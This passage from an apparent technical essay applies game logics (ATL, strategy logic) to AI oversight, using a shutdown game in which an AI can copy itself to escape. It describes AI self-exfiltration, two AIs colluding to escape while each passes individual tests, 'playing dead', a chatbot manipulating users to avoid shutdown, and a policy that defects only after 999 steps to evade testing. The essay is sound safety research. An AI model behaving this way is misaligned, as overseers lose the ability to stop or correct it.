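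In ordinary ATL, the strategy of always watching satisfies ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off, because the overseer can switch to stopping the AI at any time. If strategies are irrevocable, always watching no longer satisfies the formula, because an overseer committed to watching forever can never stop the AI. The ordinary reading suits a human overseer, whose power to stop the AI depends on being free to change plans. The irrevocable reading is better for a program that nobody can change after its release.

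SL can express either reading, because the formula shows when an agent receives a new strategy and when it keeps the old one.

### The cost of full strategy logic

Model checking full SL is decidable but non-elementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2^(2^n) or 2^(2^(2^n)), bounds the time it takes. The tower needed gets taller as formulas switch more often between ∃ and ∀. A tower of four 2s equals 65,536, and a tower of five 2s is a number with 19,729 digits.

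Mogavero and colleagues prove that checking formulas with k switches is at least as hard as any problem solvable with k-fold exponential memory. Their proof needs only a game with one agent and two states, in which the agent decides at each step whether a light is on or off at the next. A strategy then amounts to an infinite sequence of on and off, so quantifying over strategies means quantifying over infinite sequences, which logicians already knew to be non-elementary. They credit Arnaud Da Costa and colleagues, who had a similar proof for a logic with strategy contexts, so using contexts doesn't avoid the problem. *Dependences in Strategy Logic* (2017) shows that full SL is TOWER-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in time bounded by a tower of exponentials whose height depends on the input.

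For a fixed formula, however, the algorithm of Mogavero and colleagues takes polynomial time in the size of the game, which they see as a reason to expect practical uses. This is plausible for the formulas above, which are short and can be written with a single switch between ∃ and ∀, but it doesn't help with requirements that switch between them many times.

Another limit is that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of full SL, whether any game satisfies it. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017) recall this undecidability result in *Reasoning about Strategies*. It matters, for instance, to someone who wants to know whether an oversight procedure with certain properties is possible before trying to build one.

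### Cheaper fragments

Because of these difficulties, Mogavero and colleagues looked for parts of SL that are easier to check. The most useful is one-goal strategy logic, SL[1G], in which every temporal goal has its own block of quantifiers. It contains ATL* and can express more. With three agents, for example, ∀x ∃y ∀z (a, x)(b, y)(c, z) X p means that for every plan of a, b has a plan that makes p true at the next step whatever c does. They prove that no ATL* formula is equivalent to this one by constructing two games that it can distinguish but no ATL* formula can.

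Checking SL[1G] is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as ATL*, because of a property called elementariness. In principle, a strategy y that comes after ∀x could depend on everything in x, including what x prescribes for situations that never arise. With only one goal, y's move after a given history needs to depend only on the moves the earlier strategies make after that same history. So a checker can choose moves one step at a time instead of whole strategies. The 2017 paper shows that deciding whether some game satisfies an SL[1G] formula also takes at most doubly exponential time.

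The worked overseer formula is not in SL[1G], because two goals share the strategy x. It falls in the conjunctive-goal fragment, SL[CG], where "and" may join several goals under one block of quantifiers. *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* (2020) studies a logic that translates into this fragment. A formula of this logic assigns each coalition a goal and is true if the agents have a joint strategy in which each coalition's part is enough to secure its goal. The overseer requirement assigns G not-free to the overseer and G supervised to the overseer and the AI together, and the joint strategy is watching and working. Checking a formula against a game takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula and polynomial time in the size of the game.

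The requirement can also be written in an older language, the Game Logic of Alur and colleagues, which separates the choice of a strategy from the choice between "every run" and "some run". In Game Logic, the requirement is that the overseer has a strategy such that G not-free holds on every run and G supervised holds on some run. Model checking for Game Logic is also 2EXPTIME-complete.

A checker doesn't need automata for this formula. It can look for a set of supervised states in which the overseer has a move such that every reply keeps the game out of *free* for good and some reply leads back into the set. In the shutdown game, *watch* is such a move. The doubly exponential bound applies to the fragment as a whole, and many useful formulas in it are far easier to check.

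The equilibrium formula needs "if ... then" between goals, so it belongs to the larger Boolean-goal fragment, SL[BG]. Mogavero and colleagues could only place the fragment's complexity between doubly exponential and non-elementary. The equilibrium formula switches between ∃ and ∀ only once, however many agents take part, so the tower of exponentials that grows with the number of switches doesn't affect it.

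The table lists the worst-case costs for a game written out as a full table of moves.

| Logic | What it adds | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | what a coalition can enforce, with one temporal operator at a time | linear in game size × formula length |
| ATL* | any combination of temporal operators on one run | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Game Logic | "every run" and "some run" under the same coalition strategy | 2EXPTIME-complete |
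| SL[1G] | any order of ∃ and ∀ in front of one goal | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| SL[CG] | several goals that share strategies, joined by "and" | doubly exponential in the formula, polynomial in the game |
| SL[BG] | any Boolean combination of such goals, including Nash equilibrium | between doubly exponential and non-elementary, left open in 2011 |
| ATL with strategy contexts | inner claims that keep the outer strategies | non-elementary |
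| Full SL | unrestricted use of strategy variables | non-elementary (TOWER-complete) |

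## Can gaining power be stated as gaining abilities?

Each formula so far concerns a particular outcome, such as an escape or a shutdown. Worries about AI and power are less specific, because an AI might collect options that would help it with almost any goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls this "optionality", meaning that an agent reaches states from which it can achieve more future goals. Similarly, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers an agent more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

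ATL suggests an exact way to state gains in power as gains in ability. Given a fixed list of goals, an agent's power at a state is the set of those goals it can enforce there, and the agent gains power when the game moves to a state where this set has grown. The one-step version is the list of sets of outcomes that a coalition can force, which game theorists record in an effectivity function, as *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) describes.

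No paper seems to state power-seeking by AI in ATL or strategy logic, though this is based on two searches of arXiv and none of the wider web. The closest work is *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026), which classifies a coalition's one-step control over a fact and gives the containment of AI as one motive. The definition above is therefore only a candidate, and the shutdown game is a convenient place to test it.

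### Counting abilities in the shutdown game

Take the list F off, G not-off, F free and G not-free. The players can enforce these goals:

| State | AI | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| supervised | G not-free | F off, G not-off, G not-free |
| free | G not-off, F free | G not-off, F free |
| off | F off, G not-free | F off, G not-free |

At free, the AI avoids off by staying, and the overseer avoids it by looking away whenever the AI comes back.

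Neither of the AI's sets at supervised and free contains the other. When the AI escapes, it becomes able to enforce two more goals but can no longer enforce G not-free, because the game is already at free. By the definition, escaping is neither a gain nor a loss of power. Tarsney expects this to be the usual situation, since most real choices close off some possibilities that the alternatives leave open.

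Some of the entries are also empty. At free, everyone can "enforce" F free because it already holds. At off, each player has two goals to its name and no choice to make. To remove such cases, we can count a goal φ only if the agent can enforce it and the empty coalition can't:

```
⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ ∧ ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ
```

With this filter, the AI has one real ability in the supervised state (G not-free), one in the free state (G not-off) and none in the off state. Its count is the same before and after the escape, so counting its abilities does not show its gain in power, although the overseer's count falls from three to one.

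The overseer had to lose an ability, because if the AI can enforce G not-off, the overseer cannot enforce F off. Otherwise the two strategies played together would produce a run that both reaches off and never does. Wang proves the one-step version of this. The result partly answers a question Tarsney leaves open about when one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. On Tarsney's own definition it need not. He imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it, so each has absolute power. In ATL, none of them can enforce a topping if the others have a move that refuses it, even if they would never make that move. One agent's power to enforce a goal always rules out another's power to enforce the opposite goal, but both can have the power to enforce the same goal, as the AI and the overseer do with G not-off at free.

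### Acquiring an ability

"The AI can acquire the power to avoid shutdown" translates into a nested formula:

```
⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G not-off
```

The inner part is true only in the state *free*, so the whole formula means that the AI can force the game into *free*. The formula is false in the state *supervised*, because an overseer who always watches prevents this.

This formula is of limited use because, in any game where off is final, it is equivalent to ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G not-off. Suppose the AI can force the game to a state from which it can avoid off forever. The game can't have passed through off on the way, since it would still be there. The AI could therefore avoid off from the start, by following the plan that reaches that state and then the plan that avoids off. Goals of the form "reach p" behave the same way in every game, because an agent that can force its way to a state where it can enforce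 F p can already enforce F p. Some other goals behave differently. At free, the AI can't enforce G not-free, but it can return to supervised and enforce it there. When off is final, though, whether the AI gains the power to avoid shutdown depends on what somebody else does.

We can capture that dependence by treating the AI and the overseer as one coalition in the outer part. The resulting formula is true at supervised, because copy and away together lead to free. The overseer's carelessness is enough for this to happen, even if the overseer doesn't want it.

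| Formula | Meaning | At supervised |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G not-off | the AI can force its way to the power to avoid shutdown | false |
| ⟨⟨AI, overseer⟩⟩F⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G not-off | the AI can get this power if the overseer slips | true |
| ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G not-off | the overseer can keep the AI from ever getting it | true |

All three formulas are plain ATL, so checking them takes linear time in the size of the table. To make the middle formula false, a designer has to change the game, for example by adding a firewall that blocks copying even when nobody is watching.

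### Who writes the list of goals?

Part of the trouble with the count comes from the goals on the list. "Never free" fails forever once the AI has visited free, even if it then returns to supervision and stays there. We can instead use goals about where the game ends up. For a set of states X, the ATL* goal F G X means that from some step on, the game stays inside X. With three states there are six sets to consider, leaving out the empty set and the set of all states.

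| Where the game settles | AI at supervised | AI at free | Overseer at supervised | Overseer at free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {supervised} | no | no | no | no |
| {free} | no | yes | no | no |
| {off} | no | no | yes | no |
| {supervised, free} | no | yes | yes | yes |
| {supervised, off} | yes | yes | yes | no |
| {free, off} | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Number enforceable | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Escaping now counts as a gain under the definition. The AI can enforce four goals instead of two, including the original two, while the overseer can enforce two instead of four. The AI keeps its original goals because it can return to the supervised state. It can therefore make the game settle in the same places from the free state as from the supervised state, one step later.

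If we put every set on the list to avoid choosing goals, we still have to choose the states, and the count depends on that choice. Tarsney considers a similar measure, the highest probability that an agent can give to an event, averaged over all events. Suppose the model splits the state supervised in two according to whether the AI writes its reports in a serif or a sans-serif typeface. The AI can then make the game settle in "serif or off" or in "sans-serif or off", so its count rises, though we wouldn't call choosing a typeface power. The count can also miss power. If we delete the move return, an escaped AI can only stay free, so the empty coalition can enforce everything that the AI can, and the filter leaves the AI with no real ability. This happens because the model has no states for what the escaped copy does, and so gives it nothing to control.

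Tarsney requires that an agent with randomly drawn goals be at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions. He proves that no measure of power meeting this requirement can rank all positions if we know nothing about the agent's goals.

Suppose an agent could be in either of two positions, each with ten possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the rest equally good prefers the first position, where it avoids the bad outcome with certainty instead of with probability 11/12. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, where it gets what it wants with probability 1/4 instead of 1/9. Neither position gives more power for every kind of goal. This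 problem doesn't arise for an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty, since that position is at least as good as any other for every goal.

A list of goals therefore always reflects somebody's judgment. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, reduce the list to one item, resisting shutdown. They argue that an AI seeking power under nearly any definition will avoid shutdown, and that an AI that accepts shutdown can do only limited damage before somebody notices and turns it off. In their model, the agent can never leave a "safe" state once it enters one. They warn about "playing dead", where an agent goes to a state that resembles a safe one but that it can leave. If a modeler mislabels such a state as off, ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off could be true without the overseer having any lasting control. The formula ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G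 off avoids this, because it requires that the overseer can force the system into a state from which the AI stays off whatever anybody does.

At the other extreme, the list can be random. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) trains agents to complete a task while penalizing them for changing their ability to complete a range of other tasks. In small grid worlds, the agents behaved cautiously but effectively even when the other tasks were randomly generated. Turner doesn't claim that the method reliably prevents power-seeking. The penalty is useful here because it applies to each ability separately. Comparing the AI's sets this way on the original four-goal list shows that the escape removes one real ability and adds another, even though the count stays at one.

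Neither approach separates harmless abilities from dangerous ones. Wang wants a contained AI to be unable to force critical facts to be true or false, since an AI that can guarantee there will be no breach might use that guarantee as leverage. But in the shutdown game, the AI can enforce G not-free by always working. We could remove that ability only by letting the game reach free even when the AI doesn't choose to copy, which would make things worse. Whether a rule should limit the AI's abilities or protect the overseer's instead is a separate question.

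### Averaging over rewards instead

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replace the list with a probability distribution over reward functions, which assign a number to each state. Their measure, POWER, is roughly the average, over these reward functions, of the best long-run reward the agent can collect from a state, leaving out the reward for the state it is already in. They use a Markov decision process, which treats everything except one agent as part of the environment, so applying POWER to the shutdown game requires fixing the overseer's behavior. Suppose the overseer always watches, each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the agent values the future almost as much as the present. POWER is then 1/2 at off, where the AI has one place to end up, 2/3 at supervised, where it can pick the better of two, and about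 3/4 at free, where it can pick the best of three. If the overseer always looks away, POWER is 2/3 at both supervised and free, and escaping gains the AI nothing because it could leave at any time. Unlike a yes-or-no ability, POWER comes in degrees, but it depends on an assumption about what the overseer will do, whereas enforcement must hold whatever the overseer does. The choice of distribution also determines much of the result, as the choice of list did. Turner and colleagues note that if only the dead state carries any reward, that state has the most POWER, so their theorems cover most distributions but not all.

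### How much, how soon, how often

⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off is true whether the overseer needs one step to stop the AI or a thousand. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that such differences of degree matter for the argument about AI risk. Most people want money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to gain control over all of humanity. An argument that AI will disempower humanity has to be about that last ambition. A set of enforceable goals can reflect these differences only if it includes having a little money and having a lot as separate goals. Other kinds of degree, such as probabilities and budgets, need other extensions of the logic.

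For speed and frequency, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023), in *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing*, offer a logic called HyperATL*_S. In ATL*, a nested ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ starts a new run and the formula loses track of the old one. HyperATL*_S gives each run a name, so that a formula can compare two runs step by step. This formula means that coalition A can reach a goal strictly sooner than coalition B can:

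```
⟨⟨A⟩⟩π. ⟦B⟧π'. (¬goal_π') U (¬goal_π' ∧ goal_π)
```

The first part picks strategies for A and lets π be any run they allow. In the second part, whatever strategies B uses, they allow some run π' that makes the rest of the formula true. The rest requires π to reach the goal at a step when π' has not yet reached it. So the formula compares A's worst case with B's worst case.

In Beutner and Finkbeiner's example, a scheduler grants work to two workers. If both workers request it and the scheduler agrees, work starts at the next step. If only one requests it, work starts a step later. All three agents together can therefore start work sooner than the scheduler and one worker can. In plain ATL, both coalitions can enforce F work, so their abilities look the same.

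Another formula compares how often coalitions reach a goal by requiring π to be at the goal whenever π' is, and at least once when π' is not. Beutner and Finkbeiner say that strategy logic cannot express these comparisons, because it can only combine conditions that each concern a single run. The S in their logic's name stands for strategy sharing, which forces several agents to follow the same plan. A formula can then state that a group of robots sharing one strategy reaches a target as fast as it could with separate ones.

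These comparisons don't directly measure a gain in power, because both runs start at the same state. They can rank the overseer against the AI at supervised, but not the AI at supervised against the AI at free. To make the second comparison, a modeler could run two copies of the game side by side, one starting at supervised and the other at free.

HyperATL*_S can also express a kind of power between "can enforce" and "cannot". A strategy is "good enough" if it succeeds on every input sequence for which some strategy would have succeeded. In the shutdown game, with the overseer's moves as the inputs and free as the goal, the AI has no good-enough strategy, because it must copy at once to escape an overseer who looks away only at the first step, but work first to escape one who looks away only at the second. If the AI instead sees the overseer's move before choosing its own, the strategy "work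 while watched, copy at the first lapse" is good enough. ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F free is still false, since the overseer may never look away, but the AI will escape any overseer who looks away even once before stopping it. An assessment based only on what the AI can enforce would not distinguish the two games.

In the worst case, each named run in a comparison can add two exponentials to the checking time. A formula with two runs may therefore take quadruply exponential time, and no fixed number of exponentials bounds the time for formulas with arbitrarily many runs. Beutner and Finkbeiner built a checker, HyMASMC, and ran it on standard example models with 20 random formulas from each of five templates, although they note that not every template makes sense for every model. Most checks took under a second, and the largest scheduler model took about half a minute on average. The checker failed on one model,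 which represents a software project and has roughly 15,000 states.

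## Should a rule limit the AI's abilities or protect people's?

A safety rule for the shutdown game can deny the AI an ability or secure one for the overseer. The table has one rule that denies the AI a guaranteed way to avoid shutdown and two about the overseer's ability to switch the AI off.

| Rule | Formula | At supervised |
|---|---|---|
| No forced escape | ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F free | true |
| Permanent switch | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off | false |
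| Careful overseer | ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off | true |

The "no forced escape" rule relies entirely on the actual overseer to keep watch. If the AI copies itself while the overseer happens to be away, it escapes even though the rule was true at that moment.

"Permanent switch" would work even with a neglectful overseer, but it is false in this game because of copy and away. In a game where it is true, the overseer still has to decide when to use the switch but doesn't have to guard it.

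"Careful overseer" is the weaker version, and it leaves the guarding of the switch to the overseer.

### What an AI's inability guarantees

Wang studies rules of the "no forced escape" kind by adding an operator for "coalition C is unable to ensure φ" to Coalition Logic, the one-step logic. The operator is only an abbreviation for ¬[C]φ, so it doesn't let anyone express anything new. Its use is that it makes the laws of inability easy to list, and several plausible ones turn out to be false:

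| If this is true | does this follow? | Valid? | Counterexample at supervised, or elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group can't ensure φ | No part of the group can | yes | |
| An agent can't ensure φ | No larger group can | no | The AI can't ensure free, but the AI and the overseer can |
| An agent can't ensure "φ or ψ" | It can't ensure φ | yes | |
| It can't ensure φ and can't ensure ψ | It can't ensure "φ or ψ" | no | The AI can't ensure off or ensure free, but copying ensures one of them |
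| It can't ensure φ | It can't ensure "φ and ψ" | yes | |
| It can't ensure φ | The others can ensure not-φ | no | The game with two coins |

The fourth row matters for anyone who tests a system against a list of harms. An AI that can't force a data leak and can't force a power cut may still have a move that guarantees one or the other, with somebody else's choice deciding which. The tester should check that the AI can't force "leak or power cut", which implies that it can't force either one.

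Wang proves the last row with the two-coin game, which game theorists call matching pennies. A containment problem can have the same form, for example when the AI can try either of two doors at each step and the overseer can guard only one. The AI can't force its way out, since any fixed plan it chooses can be defeated by some way of guarding. But the overseer can't be sure of keeping it in either, because any fixed guarding plan leaves one door unguarded at each step, and an AI that picks its door by tossing a coin gets through half the time. "No forced escape" is therefore true in this game even though the overseer has no means of preventing an escape.

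A rule about the overseer's ability is stronger here than one about the AI's, because if the overseer can enforce G not-free, the AI can't enforce F free. The converse fails, as in the example of the two doors. So when a designer can write a safety requirement either as "the AI can't force it" or as "the overseer can prevent it", the second wording guarantees at least as much. Both are true in the shutdown game.

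Wang warns that a system's inability to force harm is not a complete safety guarantee, since some combination of everyone's moves may still cause the harm. An outcome is impossible only if all the players acting together cannot bring it about. The rule that excludes escape is therefore ¬⟨⟨AI, overseer⟩⟩F free. It is false in the shutdown game and becomes true with a firewall that blocks unwatched copying.

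ATL also leaves out some distinctions that matter in practice. An agent may have a winning move but not know it, or lack the computing power to find it. An agent may also gain an ability later by learning or acquiring resources, which ATL can represent only if the person who writes the table includes the states in which the AI has gained that ability.

### Several AI agents

The second row of the table matters most when there is more than one AI. In Wang's countermodel, two agents each choose a or b, and a fact p becomes true only if both choose a. Neither agent can ensure p alone, because the other may choose b, but they can ensure it together.

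Suppose one AI in a company can read the AI system's files but has no internet connection, and another has a connection but can't read the files. A copy gets out only if the first passes the files on while the second sends them, and nobody else can intervene. Then ¬⟨⟨AI₁⟩⟩F free and ¬⟨⟨AI₂⟩⟩F free are both true, but so is ⟨⟨AI₁, AI₂⟩⟩F free. An evaluator who tested the agents one at a time would pass both.

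The law in the first row of the table solves this problem. If the coalition of all the AIs can't enforce an escape, then no smaller group of them can. Ten AIs can form 1,023 different groups, and one formula with all ten in the coalition covers every group. The law also holds for strategies over many steps, because some members of a larger group can follow the smaller group's plan while the rest do anything.

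This check assumes that the AIs coordinate perfectly, since a coalition chooses its strategies together. If they can't communicate, the check may raise a false alarm, which is the safer kind of error. A more serious gap is that a concurrent game structure has a fixed number of players. If an AI can start new copies of itself, the modeler has to include those copies as players from the beginning, or the coalition of all AIs will be missing members. The rule also doesn't cover a coalition of the AIs with a person who helps them, knowingly or not.

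### What the overseer keeps

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues listed what a "corrigible" AI system, one that accepts correction, should do. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the list includes tolerating attempts to switch the system off, not deceiving the programmers, repairing broken safety measures, and preserving the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system as it evolves. The last item is close to "permanent switch", but it is a requirement on the AI's conduct, while the ATL formula is a condition on the whole game.

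A designer can make "permanent switch" true in two ways. The firewall removes the AI's route to free. A remote stop instead lets the overseer move the system from free to off, whatever the AI does. With the remote stop, the AI can still escape when the overseer isn't watching, but the overseer can end the escape at any time. So the rule secures the overseer's power without restricting where the AI goes. Whether this is enough depends on how much harm an escaped copy can do before somebody stops it.

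The "careful overseer" compromise guarantees less than it seems to. In any game where off is final, it is equivalent to plain ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off. An overseer carrying out a plan that reaches off can complete it from every state along the way, and once the game reaches off, it stays there, so the overseer never loses the ability to reach off. For example, the overseer can satisfy the rule by stopping the AI at once.

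The rule is therefore still true if we remove the move watch, although the overseer can then be sure of keeping the switch only by using it. To specify an AI that works while the overseer keeps control, we need the earlier strategy-logic formula, which requires both demands to hold under the same overseer strategy and is false without watch.

Even a permanent off switch gives people only part of what they need. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three conditions for safety that relies on human intervention: enough information to recognize a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop the activity. An organization may also keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it. The formula ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off covers only the workable way to stop. It allows any finite delay before shutdown, places no condition on what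 happens afterward, and assumes that the overseer sees the state of the game.

The shutdown game is a small example of the last problem. If we again leave out goals that are certain anyway, the overseer can enforce three at supervised and none at off. By stopping the AI, the overseer loses all three, and the AI gains nothing. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make the more general point that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because sufficient disruption is enough. They define control as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, which excludes foregone conclusions as our filter does.

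On this view, a rule should protect a list of things that people want to remain able to do. For the overseer, the list might contain switching the AI off and keeping it running:

```
⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G( not-off → (⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off ∧ ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G not-off) )
```

The condition "not-off" is necessary because using one ability can destroy another. Without it, the overseer would break the rule by switching the AI off. The formula is false in the original game and true with either the firewall or the remote stop. It still omits half of Chin and colleagues' definition, the ability to set and change goals, because whoever writes the formula fixes the goals in advance. Listing more goals helps only if the list includes those that people will later adopt.

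Enforcement is also a demanding standard for ordinary human abilities. A farmer can't enforce the sale of a harvest, since everybody could refuse to buy it, so a rule that protects only what the farmer alone can enforce wouldn't protect the farmer's living. *Logics for Strategic Reasoning of Socially Interacting Rational Agents* (2023), an overview of the field, calls ATL's assumption that other agents are complete adversaries a "rather narrow and extreme perspective", because real agents are seldom complete allies or complete enemies. It surveys richer logics that account for the other agents' goals. A simpler repair within ATL is to treat the farmer and the buyers as one coalition and require that no AI can take away their joint ability to make the sale. But that assumes people will cooperate, and an AI may disrupt that cooperation.

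So worst-case reasoning makes a rule that limits the AI's abilities easier to satisfy and a rule that protects people's abilities harder to satisfy. One possible counter is enough to show that the AI can't enforce something, and one possible saboteur is enough to show that people can't.

### Danger as the power to harm

None of these rules refers to what the players want. Li and Lorini, in *Reasoning about Welfare-Affecting Capabilities in Concurrent Games*, add preferences to the game by having each agent rank all the runs that can start from a given state. They call a strategy strongly harmful to a coalition H if every run it allows is among the worst possible for every member of H. A coalition C is a danger to H if C has such a strategy.

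They also define a weaker notion, in which every run the strategy allows is at least as bad for H as every run it excludes. Their logic uses only the strong notion, because their technical results depend on best and worst outcomes.

Their example has three robots and three rooms in a row. Robot 0 starts in the middle room and tries to reach a charging station in the left or right room. Robot 1 guards the right room and robot 2 the left, and each can block or free its passage at every step. The guards try to keep robot 0 away from the stations. If both block forever, robot 0 gets its worst outcome, so the two guards together are a danger to it. Neither guard is a danger alone, since the other may open its passage. Robot 1 blocking the right room forever is only weakly harmful.

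The logic can also nest these claims. In the example, robot 0 isn't a danger to the guards at the start, but robots 0 and 1 together can bring about a state in which it is, because robot 1 can let robot 0 in.

But once robot 0 is in a room with a station, the guards have already failed, and every run from there is equally bad for them. The definition then wrongly counts any robot as a danger to the guards, even one that does nothing. The same problem arose when we counted abilities, since everyone at free could "enforce" F free. Li and Lorini require that no agent be indifferent between all the runs from a state, which would exclude such cases, but their example doesn't meet the requirement in these rooms. The shutdown game doesn't meet it at off, where only one run is possible.

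To relate their logic to plain ATL, Li and Lorini add two facts for each agent i, "agent i is harmed" and "agent i is benefited". The claim "C has a strategy that harms H and makes φ true at the next step" becomes ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X(harmed_H ∧ φ), where harmed_H means that every member of H is harmed. Further formulas require that all agents together can always benefit or harm any given agent at the next step, and that nobody is benefited and harmed at once. This works on tree-shaped games, where each state has only one possible past, so a label on a state can record whether the step into it followed one of the agent's worst runs.

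The translated formula is only polynomially longer than the original. Li and Lorini conclude that deciding whether some game satisfies a formula of their logic is EXPTIME-complete, the same as for ATL, and PSPACE-complete for the one-step part. These results apply to testing whether a requirement about harm is consistent, not to checking whether a particular game meets it.

One step of the translation doesn't seem to match the definition. "C is a danger to H" becomes ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X harmed_H, which only requires C to push H along a worst run for one step. But a strongly harmful strategy must produce a worst run from beginning to end, which would be closer to ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X⟨⟨C⟩⟩G harmed_H. The two formulas differ if C can start the harm and H can stop it one step later. The complexity result depends on the translation, so it should count as provisional until this mismatch is resolved.

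To test whether "danger" captures disempowerment, we can apply the definition to the shutdown game, ignoring the condition on indifference. Suppose the overseer's worst runs are those in which the AI ends up free for good. The AI is then a danger at free, where it can stay, but not at supervised, where the overseer can watch. So at supervised the definition is as reassuring as "no forced escape", although one careless step by the overseer would make the AI a danger.

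Suppose the overseer cares only about how much work gets done, and an escaped AI keeps working. The overseer's worst run from the free state is the one in which the AI returns and the overseer stops it at once. The AI can't force that run, because the overseer can always choose not to stop it. Under the definition, the escaped AI is therefore no danger to the overseer, even though the overseer can no longer stop it unless it returns.

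This happens because Li and Lorini take harming someone to mean bringing about a bad outcome for them. They contrast this with the comparative account, on which harm makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Disempowerment is comparative, since it leaves people able to do less than before. A modeler could make "danger" cover the loss of the switch by ranking every run in which people lose it as a worst run, but only by first classifying the loss as harm.

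Li and Lorini plan two refinements. One would count a coalition as a danger if it has a strategy that causes harm with high probability. The other, "strong danger", would require that the harmful strategy be rational for the coalition to choose.

### Control as a property of the AI's policy

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, take a different approach. They define control with a causal model, a graph in which arrows show which variables influence which. The AI makes an early decision, a person then asks for shutdown or doesn't, the AI makes another decision, and the AI together with any subagents it has created shuts down or keeps going. At the end the person receives some amount of utility, a number for how good the result is for them. Their central property, shutdown instructability, has three parts:

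- **Obedience:** if we intervene in the model and set the request to "shut down", the system shuts down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance:** the AI's policy ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, shutting down has the higher expected utility.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down would leave the person with an expected utility of at least zero, the neutral level.

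Carey and Everitt prove that a policy with all three properties has an expected utility of at least zero for the person. Caution closes the loophole in which an AI makes itself so indispensable that even an attentive person would never ask it to stop. The formula ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off does not address this essential-services problem.

The biggest difference from the ATL rules is that shutdown instructability requires the AI's own policy to keep the person vigilant, whereas "careful overseer" leaves vigilance to the overseer. An AI that hides information or uses threats to avoid shutdown therefore fails the test.

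Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to maximize the time a user spends with it. It can manipulate the user's decision to leave, and it can open a new chat window after the user asks it to stop. Under one policy, the chatbot manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but it still shuts down exactly when it should because it has worked out what the user originally wanted. Carey and Everitt call such a policy shutdown aligned. But if the user's values change and they simply want the chatbot to obey, the same policy gives an expected utility of −1, while shutting down would give 0.

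Carey and Everitt test whether a person is really in control by considering changes in what the person wants and how they act. A policy is non-obstructive if, even after such a change, the person does at least as well with it as with a shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it passes this test for every change that leaves the person vigilant.

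These definitions are hard to apply because vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true utility. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that optimizes the AI's task subject to the three conditions, but they acknowledge that a designer who knew the person's utility function could build an AI to maximize it, and would have much less need for instructions. They also note that ensuring vigilance with probability 1 is a strict requirement that existing methods may not meet.

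Their definition also applies to the AI's policy paired with a particular person, whereas the ATL rules apply to everything the players could do. Suppose the AI in the shutdown game always works, the work is worth having, and stopping it does no harm. This AI is shutdown instructable even if the overseer never watches, because there is never a moment when the overseer ought to ask for shutdown. "Permanent switch" is false in the same game, since the AI could copy itself while the overseer is away.

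## Does an ability show what an agent will do?

An ATL formula is about whether some strategy exists, but a deployed agent follows only one strategy, its policy. Compare two policies for the AI in the shutdown game:

- **Policy P** works at every step.
- **Policy Q** works for 999 steps and copies at the 1,000th.

Suppose also that under either policy the AI would stay at free if it got there. If the overseer looks away at the 1,000th step, the AI escapes under Q but not under P.

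No ATL formula about the game can distinguish the two policies, because a formula's truth depends only on the table of moves, which is the same under both. ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F free is false and ⟨⟨AI, overseer⟩⟩F free is true whichever policy the AI has. A test of 999 steps can't distinguish the policies either, because the AI works at every step under both. A test of 1,000 steps would catch Q but miss a policy that first copies at step 1,001.

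### Fixing the policy in the model

The simplest remedy is to delete every row of the table in which the AI makes a move that its policy doesn't make. The overseer still has all three moves at supervised:

| Overseer's move | Next state under P, and under Q before step 1,000 | Next state under Q at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| watch | supervised | off |
| away | supervised | free |
| stop | off | off |

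The remaining game can reach free under Q but not under P, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G not-free is true for P and false for Q. The "permanent switch" rule, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off, is false in the full game and under Q. It is true under P because the game then stays in states where the overseer can reach off.

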